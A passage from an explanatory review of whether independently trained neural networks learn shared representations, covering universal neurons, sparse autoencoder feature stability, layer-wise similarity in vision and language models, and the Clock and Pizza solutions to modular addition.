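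A rotation that works on new items is therefore much better evidence of shared structure than a linear stitch that works on the same items. The two spaces may still not be rotated copies of each other, because a rotation can align the directions that matter for recall while leaving the others badly matched. The result with 256 directions is consistent with this.

Cheng and colleagues also tried more flexible maps. Ordinary ridge regression, a linear map with a penalty on large coefficients, was significantly better than the rotation in one pair of models and worse in 11. After the researchers rescaled the regression's output, it was better in four pairs, worse in three and not significantly different in 13, so much of the rotation's apparent advantage came from giving the vectors the right size. The comparison can't rule out that the true relation includes modest stretching as well as rotation,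 because the regression had to fit millions of coefficients to so few facts.

The experiment also provides little evidence that models converge as they get larger. Seven donor models supplied vectors to the same recipient, Llama-3.1-8B. The largest donor, with 27 billion parameters, had the lowest success rate at 35%, while a related model with 3 billion parameters reached 45%. Larger donors had no visible advantage, though the comparison is rough because the facts and layers varied from pair to pair.

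## Shared neurons, features and dimensions

A rotation that maps one model's vectors onto another's is good evidence that the two models arrange things alike, but it doesn't show whether they share any individual features. In the invented networks A and B from the first section, network B's second neuron gives 4, 3 and −1 for apple, orange and car, the same values as network A's first neuron. If network B were network A rotated by 45 degrees instead of 90, the usual similarity measures would still give a perfect score, but neither of network B's neurons would match either of network A's.

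This difference matters because the natural abstraction hypothesis is about particular concepts. Researchers have looked for three kinds of matching parts: single neurons, the features that sparse autoencoders extract, and the dimensions that underlie a model's table of similarities.

### The universality claim

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet, each from a different random start. They recorded every neuron's output on the validation images and correlated it with the output of every neuron in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some features recurred almost exactly while others had no close counterpart.

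When Li and colleagues required each neuron to have its own partner in the other network, some of the matches became much worse. They suggested that two networks can use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six neurons and the other with five, the sixth neuron is left with an almost unrelated partner. They concluded that networks learn common subspaces (the sets of patterns that small groups of neurons can produce together) but divide them among individual neurons differently.

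Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized this kind of observation in *Zoom In*. They conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which they called universality. They define a feature as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, which is often just one neuron. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them. Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle, which they found in four image networks of different designs, including AlexNet and a ResNet.

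Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple visual features. They also described an obstacle to matching neurons. One neuron in the network they studied most closely responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features over several neurons. Two networks could contain the same features but spread them over neurons differently, and a search for matching neurons would then miss them.

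### Rosetta neurons in vision models

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for common neurons in eight vision models with different designs and objectives, five that take in pictures and three that generate them. They had a generator produce 1,600 pictures, ran these through the other models, and correlated neurons across all pictures and all positions within them. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. A generator's neuron counted as common to the whole set only if it had such a match in every model that takes in pictures.

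Each dataset typically yielded about 50 concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench, these included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, and harder-to-name things such as contours and shading. The matching and some of the models used no human labels, so at least some of these concepts don't come from people's categories.

Fifty concepts is few for networks with thousands of neurons, although requiring a match in every model is a strict test. The method also failed on the diffusion models the researchers tried.

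### Few neurons recur in language models

Language models gave a less encouraging result, even under favourable conditions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the copies and gave each neuron in one copy a score:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a randomly rotated neuron)

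The second term is the baseline. If a neuron matched random mixtures of neurons as well as it matched real ones, its excess correlation would be about zero, and individual neurons would have no special status. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed (about 1.3%), compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

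The universal neurons are mostly easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word, and for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet there is a neuron that responds to that letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to places in Canada, to medical text, or to a comma in the previous position. Some are better described by their effects, such as a neuron that makes the model more likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. Some of these neurons represent concepts about the world and others reflect how text is divided into tokens, and only the first kind matters much for natural abstractions.

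*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the models' prediction errors, so the models use these neurons even though there are few of them.

### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether universal neurons become rarer in larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of language models of up to 30 billion parameters and pairs of vision models of up to 5 billion. The models in each pair were about the same size but came from different families. A neuron counted as shared if it and a neuron in the other model were each other's best match. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts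 aren't comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' percentages.

The number of shared neurons followed a power law:

shared neurons = c × (total neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of what it was. Whether neurons "converge with scale" therefore depends on whether one measures the number of shared neurons or their fraction. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size.

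Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as a competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by how much each helps to reduce the model's errors, and assume that the importance w of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. If s is how cleanly a single neuron isolates a feature and N is the number of neurons, the network solves this problem:

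maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

The constant κ sets the total budget. Because of the logarithm, making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns, so the best solution gives some isolation to every feature down to a cutoff rank and leaves the rest in superposition. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), slower than N. The observed exponents correspond to a β of roughly 1.4 to 2. The model assumes a power law for importance, so it's not surprising that it also gives one for the number of shared neurons.

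A less obvious prediction is that as models grow, shared neurons should come closer to responding to a single feature each, while the others continue to respond to a mix. Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron in a series of OpenCLIP vision models had a single feature in common. In larger models, this was true of a higher proportion of shared neurons and a lower proportion of the others. As language models grew, shared neurons increasingly affected a small set of output tokens. Both measures are rough proxies for a neuron having a single meaning, but their results agree.

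Gurnee and colleagues took their 1–5% figure as evidence that the neuron is usually the wrong unit of analysis. But the newer results suggest that a growing number of neurons do have one recognisable function, and that they can be found by looking for neurons that recur in another model. A neuron without a match may still be meaningful, since its feature could be spread over several neurons in the other model.

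### Sparse autoencoders and the instrument problem

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover features that superposition has spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large learned list:

representation ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is for the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards a close reconstruction while keeping nearly all the a's at zero. If this procedure recovered a network's true features, researchers could compare two networks by comparing their lists of features.

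Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the spaces spanned by sparse autoencoder features are similar across different language models. As Li and colleagues found with neurons, the spaces can be similar without the individual features matching.

Individual features may not match even when they come from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of a language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting point differed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for reading the feature from the representation and for writing it back. The two autoencoders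 shared 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 each.

Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from that description where the feature would be active. However, features that appeared in more runs tended to be easier to interpret.

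The overlap fell as the list of features got longer and rose with more training. An older type of autoencoder, trained with a different sparsity penalty, was more stable. Earlier studies with shorter lists had reported over 90% overlap for GPT-2.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the representations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of their features strictly matched it. At 50 million tokens, 29% of features matched. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct representations well without having found reproducible features.

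Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will eventually match as the data grow, provided that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. This condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose a layer represents red apples, green apples, red pears and green pears, each as the sum of a vector for the kind of fruit and a vector for its colour. One autoencoder could learn features for apple, pear, red and green, while another could learn one feature for each of the four combinations. Both would have four features and reconstruct every vector exactly, but they would share none of those features.

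Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Ghosh and colleagues summarise, support this kind of explanation. They find that unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. This suggests that the autoencoders divide the same space in different ways. That would still be a problem for natural abstractions, because Chan, Lang and Jenner's version of the hypothesis requires a roughly discrete set of concepts, not just a common space that each learner can divide in its own way.

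The instability also limits comparisons between models. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share less than half of their features, a missing match between two different models may result from the autoencoders rather than from a difference between the models. A match is more informative. Thasarathan and colleagues avoid the matching step by training a single autoencoder on several vision models at once, but this method gives the models a common list of features by design.

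### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (May 2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues looked for shared features by splitting each model's table of similarities into parts. Their 162 models included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, trained with and without labels or text. Each model processed 22,248 pictures from the THINGS database, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

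For each model, they took the vectors z from the second-to-last layer and computed the similarity of every two pictures on a scale from 0 to 1:

S(i, j) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

They then looked for a table W, with one row per picture and 50 columns, whose entries are all zero or positive and for which

S(i, j) ≈ Wᵢ₁Wⱼ₁ + Wᵢ₂Wⱼ₂ + … + Wᵢ₅₀Wⱼ₅₀

Each column is a dimension, and each entry is how strongly a picture has that dimension. In a made-up example with two dimensions, "food" and "round", an apple might be (0.8, 0.6), a loaf of bread (1, 0) and a basketball (0, 1). The apple then has a similarity of 0.8 to the bread and 0.6 to the basketball, and the bread and the basketball have a similarity of 0. Banning negative numbers prevents arbitrary rotations, which would otherwise give endless equally good sets of dimensions.

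To find which dimensions recur across models, Mahner and colleagues matched each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model. They scored a dimension's universality as its average squared cosine similarity with its matches, corrected by shuffling the pictures. Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically reached only about 0.84, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 1, and the most universal dimension reached about 64% of it. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to zero.

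The researchers then showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked what the pictures had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by a meaningful concept, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a visual similarity. Dimensions based only on appearance, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at all levels of universality.

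The same pattern appeared in a check that did not use human raters. About 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between kinds of object, while about 71% of the variation in the least universal tenth was among pictures of the same kind. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting monkey brain activity and human similarity judgments.

The choice of pictures may favour this result. THINGS is organised by nameable objects, usually shown in the centre of the picture, so concepts that match human categories have many chances to appear. The ranking of models stayed much the same on ObjectNet, which has more cluttered scenes but also consists of everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models, too, were mostly built for tasks people find useful.

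They next tested what makes a model's dimensions universal, averaging the scores over each model's 50 dimensions:

| Factor | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet | Not significant |
| Amount of training data | 6 trained on ImageNet and 6 on a larger version | Not significant |
| Source of training data | 7 CLIP models of one design | Less variation than among 7 random models |
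| Learning without labels | 10 networks of one design with different objectives | Not significant after correction |
| Learning from text | 9 vision transformers trained with or without text | Not significant |
| Visual task | 23 networks of one design trained on different tasks | Large and significant |
| Number of parameters | All 162 | Correlation of 0.08, not significant |
| ImageNet accuracy | 101 | Correlation of −0.04, not significant |

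Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. This is reasonable if it means that recurring dimensions are not limited to one design or dataset, but it doesn't mean that these factors have no effect. Several comparisons involve about ten models, too few to detect a moderate difference. In the comparison of visual tasks, the type of task explained around 60% of the variation between models. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from pictures had the least universal. In a separate test, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar models trained on varied objects.

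The results for size and accuracy don't support convergence with scale, but they don't contradict Huh and colleagues' finding about 78 vision models either. This is because Huh and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while Mahner and colleagues compared every model with the whole collection. Two large models could become more alike without either becoming more typical of the collection.

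### From matching features to shared concepts

Mahner and colleagues also removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities. The correlation between this loss and the dimension's universality was only 0.01. Dimensions peculiar to one model therefore shape its overall geometry as much as the shared ones do. Two models could get a middling similarity score because they share some concepts very closely and differ in everything else, or because they are vaguely similar throughout. Matching individual dimensions can distinguish these cases, and people can then look at what the shared dimensions have in common.

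A match still doesn't guarantee that two units represent the same concept, because most of these methods rely on correlation. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same pictures. *Rosetta Neurons* describes two matched neurons that seemed to represent a dog's tongue, but in a picture with no visible tongue, both were active where the tongue would normally be.

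Using a feature to perform a task is a stronger test. *Rosetta Neurons* adjusted a generator's input to make one shared neuron less active, and the beer disappeared from a picture of a glass. Dravid and colleagues (2026) took a neuron that Pythia shared with another language model and that seemed to respond to JavaScript, and used it to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. An unmatched neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection. It responded to web code more generally. This is a single, carefully chosen case, but it tests the feature against a category that people defined independently of either model.

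## Similarity in early, middle and late layers

Shared features are weakest as evidence for shared concepts in the early layers. Photographs are full of edges, so almost any system that learns from them will find edge detectors useful. Two networks may therefore have the same edge detectors in their first layers only because their inputs have similar statistics. Features shared many layers later are more likely to represent objects such as dogs and vehicles. Early work on vision networks suggested that similarity is concentrated in the early layers, but language models follow this pattern only loosely.

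### Early and late layers in vision networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, compared layers by stitching. They kept the later layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and replaced its early layers with those of three other networks. One had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a dataset of scenes), and one from both. AlexNet's own error rate on ImageNet was 43%. The stitched networks had these error rates:

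| Last layer taken from the other network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable whatever the training data. By the fifth layer, the network trained on scenes was a poor substitute. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first layers hold a generic code for images and that the fifth is more specific to the task. Part of the drop in performance comes from the method, since a later stitch replaces more layers with the other network's. Smith and colleagues object that tight clusters make stitching too easy, but this applies mostly to late layers and would make them do better, so it can't explain why they did worse here.

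Kornblith and colleagues found the same contrast using CKA instead of stitching. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten. The early layers were similar, but the later ones were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the early similarity comes from training, not just from the architecture.

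They also varied the width of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Wider networks were more similar to one another, and early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later layers did. This fits the idea that there are few good ways to begin processing an image and that even a small network has enough capacity for them. However, networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network, which is not quite what one would expect if they were all approaching its representation.

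Late-layer similarity between networks trained on the same task is limited evidence for shared abstractions. Kornblith and colleagues found that the part shared by the second-to-last layers of two CIFAR-10 networks had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. These layers may be similar because both networks had to separate the same ten labels.

Early layers also settle first during training. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared each layer of a CIFAR-10 network at many points in training with the same layer at the end. Layers near the input reached their final form first, with an exception at the very top of the network. Freezing the layers one by one during training, starting from the input, saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new pictures. This comparison tracks one network approaching its own final state, so it doesn't show that two networks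 will end up alike, but it does suggest that the early layers depend less on the details of what the later layers learn.

### Late layers peculiar to one training run

Larger networks can also become less alike in their late layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths and compared every pair of layers within each network. In the wide or deep networks, a long run of mostly late layers had almost identical representations. The researchers call this a block structure. When they compared copies of a network trained from different random initializations, layers outside the block were fairly similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar.

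The blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training data. Shrinking the dataset without changing the network produced blocks in narrower networks too. Within a block, a single direction accounted for most of the variation, and each layer passed it on to the next. The layers added little. A simple classifier predicting the categories from each layer barely improved from the start of the block to the end, and deleting some of the layers hardly affected the network's accuracy.

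These results complicate the idea that scale makes networks converge, because adding capacity without adding data made part of the network more idiosyncratic. The dissimilarity may be narrower than it looks, though, because CKA depends mainly on the directions of greatest variation. Two networks that differ in those directions could get a low score even if they agree on everything else.

### Corresponding depths in language models

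Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared every layer of 24 language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using the neighbour score with k = 10 on 2,048 web texts. For one text, an announcement about ice climbing, the lists of ten nearest neighbours from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven texts, whereas two unrelated lists would share about 0.05 on average. The lists from layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but none of the ten neighbours at Llama's layer 30 were among those at its layer 10.

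A layer of one model was generally most similar to the layer at about the same relative depth in the other, and for every pair of models, layers at matching depths were significantly more similar than other layers. Language models therefore seem to go through a common sequence of representations, stretched or squeezed to fit the number of layers. Between Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few of Mistral's. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model has to parse its input, but that small models can shorten the more abstract work that follows.

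Similarity hardly varied with depth once each layer was compared with its best match. This conflicts with a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, which found more similarity in the early layers of older language models, and with the pattern in vision networks.

The shared neighbours are not always meaningful. Many of the texts that Llama and Gemma placed near the climbing announcement ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. It is still surprising that two separately trained models respond to the same trivial detail at the same stage, but that detail is not a natural abstraction.

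### A middle phase with general-purpose content

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer in five language models with 32 layers each. Intrinsic dimension is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe where a text lies among its neighbours. It was on the order of ten throughout, although each vector has 4,096 entries. In most of the models it peaked between about layer 7 and layer 20, but in OPT the peak came later, at about layers 17 to 23.

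They compared models with a measure called information imbalance. For each of N texts, they found its nearest neighbour in model A and looked up how that neighbour ranked by distance in model B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

The result is close to 0 if A's neighbours are also B's, and about 1 if the models are unrelated. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. Wherever two models' peaks in intrinsic dimension coincided, many pairs of layers had low values. Some layers outside the peaks also matched well, so a high intrinsic dimension is not necessary for similarity.

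In the layers before the peak, a small classifier could recover superficial facts about a sentence, such as its length or whether it contained a given word. These facts became harder to recover during the peak, while classifiers for grammar, coherence, sentiment and toxic language reached their best or nearly best accuracy. After the peak, particular words became easier to detect again, probably because the model was preparing to output a word. The peak was absent in untrained models and much lower for shuffled text. Models in which it started earlier tended to predict text better.

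This supports a three-stage account in which early layers reflect the input words, middle layers hold content useful for many purposes, and late layers turn that content into a particular output. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) propose a related account of why intermediate layers transfer better than output layers, in which a first phase composes the meaning of the input. They find that this phase takes up fewer layers as training continues.

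Translation is a good test because it changes the words but keeps most of the content. Wolfram and Schein gave English book passages to one model and German translations of them to another. Similarity was much lower than within one language, but it was still highest in the middle layers. Shared words can't explain much of this similarity. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) models sentences as trees with branches specific to each language, and predicts the same pattern within a single multilingual model, with translations most similar near the middle of the network. Trained transformers, including OLMo-3-7B on English and Polish, matched this prediction.

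### Are early layers universal and late layers not?

Whether language models are similar in their early layers depends on whether similarity due to shared vocabulary counts. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) correlated the distances between 160 passages in five language models. The correlation was at least 0.90 at the embedding layer, where each token is replaced by its vector and passages with the same words have similar representations in any model. It was lowest a quarter of the way through the network, ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 across the middle, and rose to about 0.65 at the final layer. Wolfram and Schein used different models and a different measure and found little change with depth, so the two studies don't support a single pattern of similarity across layers.

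*Convergence Without Understanding*, another 2026 comparison of language models, found similarity mainly in the layers before a model's answer is determined. It also found that untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of a high raw CKA score can therefore come from the architecture, at any depth.

The evidence on late layers is more consistent. They tend to differ when the networks have to produce different outputs. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version further trained to follow instructions. The two were similar at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on instructions, which they answer differently. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared colour words in different languages within the same model. Average CKA fell from 0.61–0.71 at the embedding layer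 to 0.29–0.56 at the last layer, depending on the model.

The old rule that vision networks become less similar in later layers can be explained by their outputs. Networks trained on scenes and on objects have to output different categories, as do networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two ordinary language models both have to predict the next word, so there is reason to expect their late layers to be similar. The exception is the blocks described by Nguyen and colleagues, which differ even between networks with the same task, data and design.

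Language models could have similar late layers simply because they share a training objective. Similarity in their middle layers is therefore stronger evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, especially when the models were trained on different languages. Comparing models trained on different modalities is an even harder test of the hypothesis.

### The layers that match vision models

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, calculated the neighbour score for every pair of layers on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions:

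| Comparison | Where similarity is highest | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | Later layers of both (layer 21 of DINOv3, layer 30 of Qwen3-8B) | 0.143 |
| Vision and vision | Later layers | 0.538 |
| Language and language | Many pairs of early-to-middle layers | about 0.5 |

The final layers were never the best match, and some matched far worse than the best layers. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which also included models of three-dimensional shapes, similarly found the best matches between modalities in the intermediate-to-late layers of both models.

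Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found a less symmetrical pattern in 44 models. They rotated one model's vectors onto another's and checked whether the step from one item to another pointed in the same direction in both:

cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

Layers of different vision models matched at corresponding depths. Between language models, many pairs of layers were similar, especially in the middle and deep layers. Nearly every language-model layer matched the deep layers of vision models, and none matched the shallow ones well. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a word already carries meaning when it enters a language model, while a vision model has to build up meaning from patches of colour.

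The language layers that match best differ between studies, but the best-matching vision layers are consistently deep ones. Shared edge detectors therefore can't account for most of the similarity between vision and language. Schnaus and colleagues' results for raw pixels showed that pictures of related things share colours and backgrounds, but if that were the main cause of the similarity, the shallow vision layers should match about as well as the deep ones.

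Herbst and colleagues also tested how many directions within each layer account for the similarity. The language models' vectors had 1,536 to 5,120 entries, but the 100 or so directions of greatest variance captured most of the similarity. When they kept far fewer, the similarity collapsed. This is compatible with the idea that models share low-dimensional summaries, but directions of high variance need not correspond to concepts.

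### What the best pair of layers hides

Many studies report only the highest score among all pairs of layers. Searching so many pairs inflates this score. It also doesn't show whether two networks are similar throughout or only at one stage. The second problem matters little for the language models in Herbst and colleagues' study, since many pairs scored about 0.5. In comparisons of vision and language, however, the highest score doesn't reliably indicate how the other pairs scored.

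The most similar pair of layers can also be the least informative about shared abstractions. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* found the highest correlation at the embedding layer, so anyone reporting only the maximum would have mistaken shared vocabulary for shared understanding.

Trends are also harder to interpret because the best layer may differ between models. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models, including newer ones, and correlated the best-layer score with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions from the DOCCI dataset, and calibration did not change the DOCCI result. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, which suggests that clean captions matter more than long ones. This is evidence that the trend Koepke and colleagues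 found to be weak in newer models is stronger with better captions. But a rising best-layer score shows only that the most similar layers of the two networks are becoming more similar. The other layers could be unchanged or becoming less similar.

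## Where independently trained models differ

Networks with high similarity scores still differ in many ways, and only some of these differences matter for shared abstractions. Two networks share an abstraction only if they ignore the same differences between inputs. Differences between networks can therefore be sorted by what they affect:

- Noise: chance variation that has no bearing on which concepts a network uses.
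- Equivalent solutions: different coordinates or procedures that preserve the same distinctions, such as the rotated apple, orange and car in the first section.
- Different groupings: one network treats two inputs as the same thing, and the other keeps them apart.

Only different groupings count directly against shared abstractions.

### Copies that differ only by chance

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. All ten reached 84–86% accuracy. As in RSA, the researchers measured the pairwise distances between each copy's representations of 1,000 pictures. They then squared the correlation between two copies' distances to get their shared variance. Shared variance fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. Networks trained on separate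 sets of pictures from the same categories showed a comparable drop.

The copies differed mostly within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the vectors for each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the shared variance was 88%. The arrangement of the categories was largely the same across copies, but which pictures of a cat were closest together was not. The labels alone don't explain the shared arrangement, because training rewards a classifier for separating the categories without specifying which should be close together.

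The 44% figure is low partly because it was measured with correlation distance, which a rotation can change. With straight-line distances, the shared variance was 74% for individual pictures and 95% for category averages. The remaining difference is in how the models group pictures, at a level of detail that the task did not reward.

The similarity between the copies was high after the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between similarity and accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found that more accurate networks are more alike, but they compared networks of different widths at the end of training, so their result doesn't imply that copies of a single design become more alike as they learn.

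A more serious difference appeared in language models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

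The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that scores zero labels every swap as implied, apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Who visited whom makes no difference to that copy's answer, so the copies clearly group sentences differently.

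The difference is unlikely to be noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work showing that the copies that use grammar and those that rely on shared words lie in separate loss basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. The copies that fail might still represent who did what to whom but not use that information in their answers.

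### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can sometimes work out a small network's entire procedure, which makes equivalent solutions easier to recognise. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used a 59-hour clock, but the procedures are easier to follow with 12.

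Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock procedure multiplies coordinates to add the angles A and B:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

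The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is one o'clock.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. For three pairs that add up to 1, the midpoints are:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0°, 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150°, 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300°, 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, because 15° and 195° are opposite directions. Each possible answer has its own line, at half the answer's angle. The network therefore has to double the midpoint's angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values. In Zhong and colleagues' simplest version, a midpoint (x, y) becomes

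(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2)

For 10 and 3, the midpoint (0.25, 0.07) becomes about (0.18, 0.09). This point is at 27 degrees, and the nearest hour is 1.

The Pizza procedure fails for pairs of opposite hours. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was right 33% of the time with a single circle and 91% with three.

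The procedure a network learned depended on its design. Attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position draws on the others, can multiply numbers. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock procedure, while those with weak attention or wider layers tended to learn Pizza. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so these two procedures don't cover everything the networks learned.

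Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and Pizza networks differ in this way. They trained 703 networks for each of four designs and examined neurons in groups. In the first layer after attention, both the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza networks arranged pairs of numbers in the same filled disc. So did the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published.

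In the one design that differed, the network received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, and it arranged the pairs on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) with coordinates (cos A, sin A, cos B, sin B). Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it.

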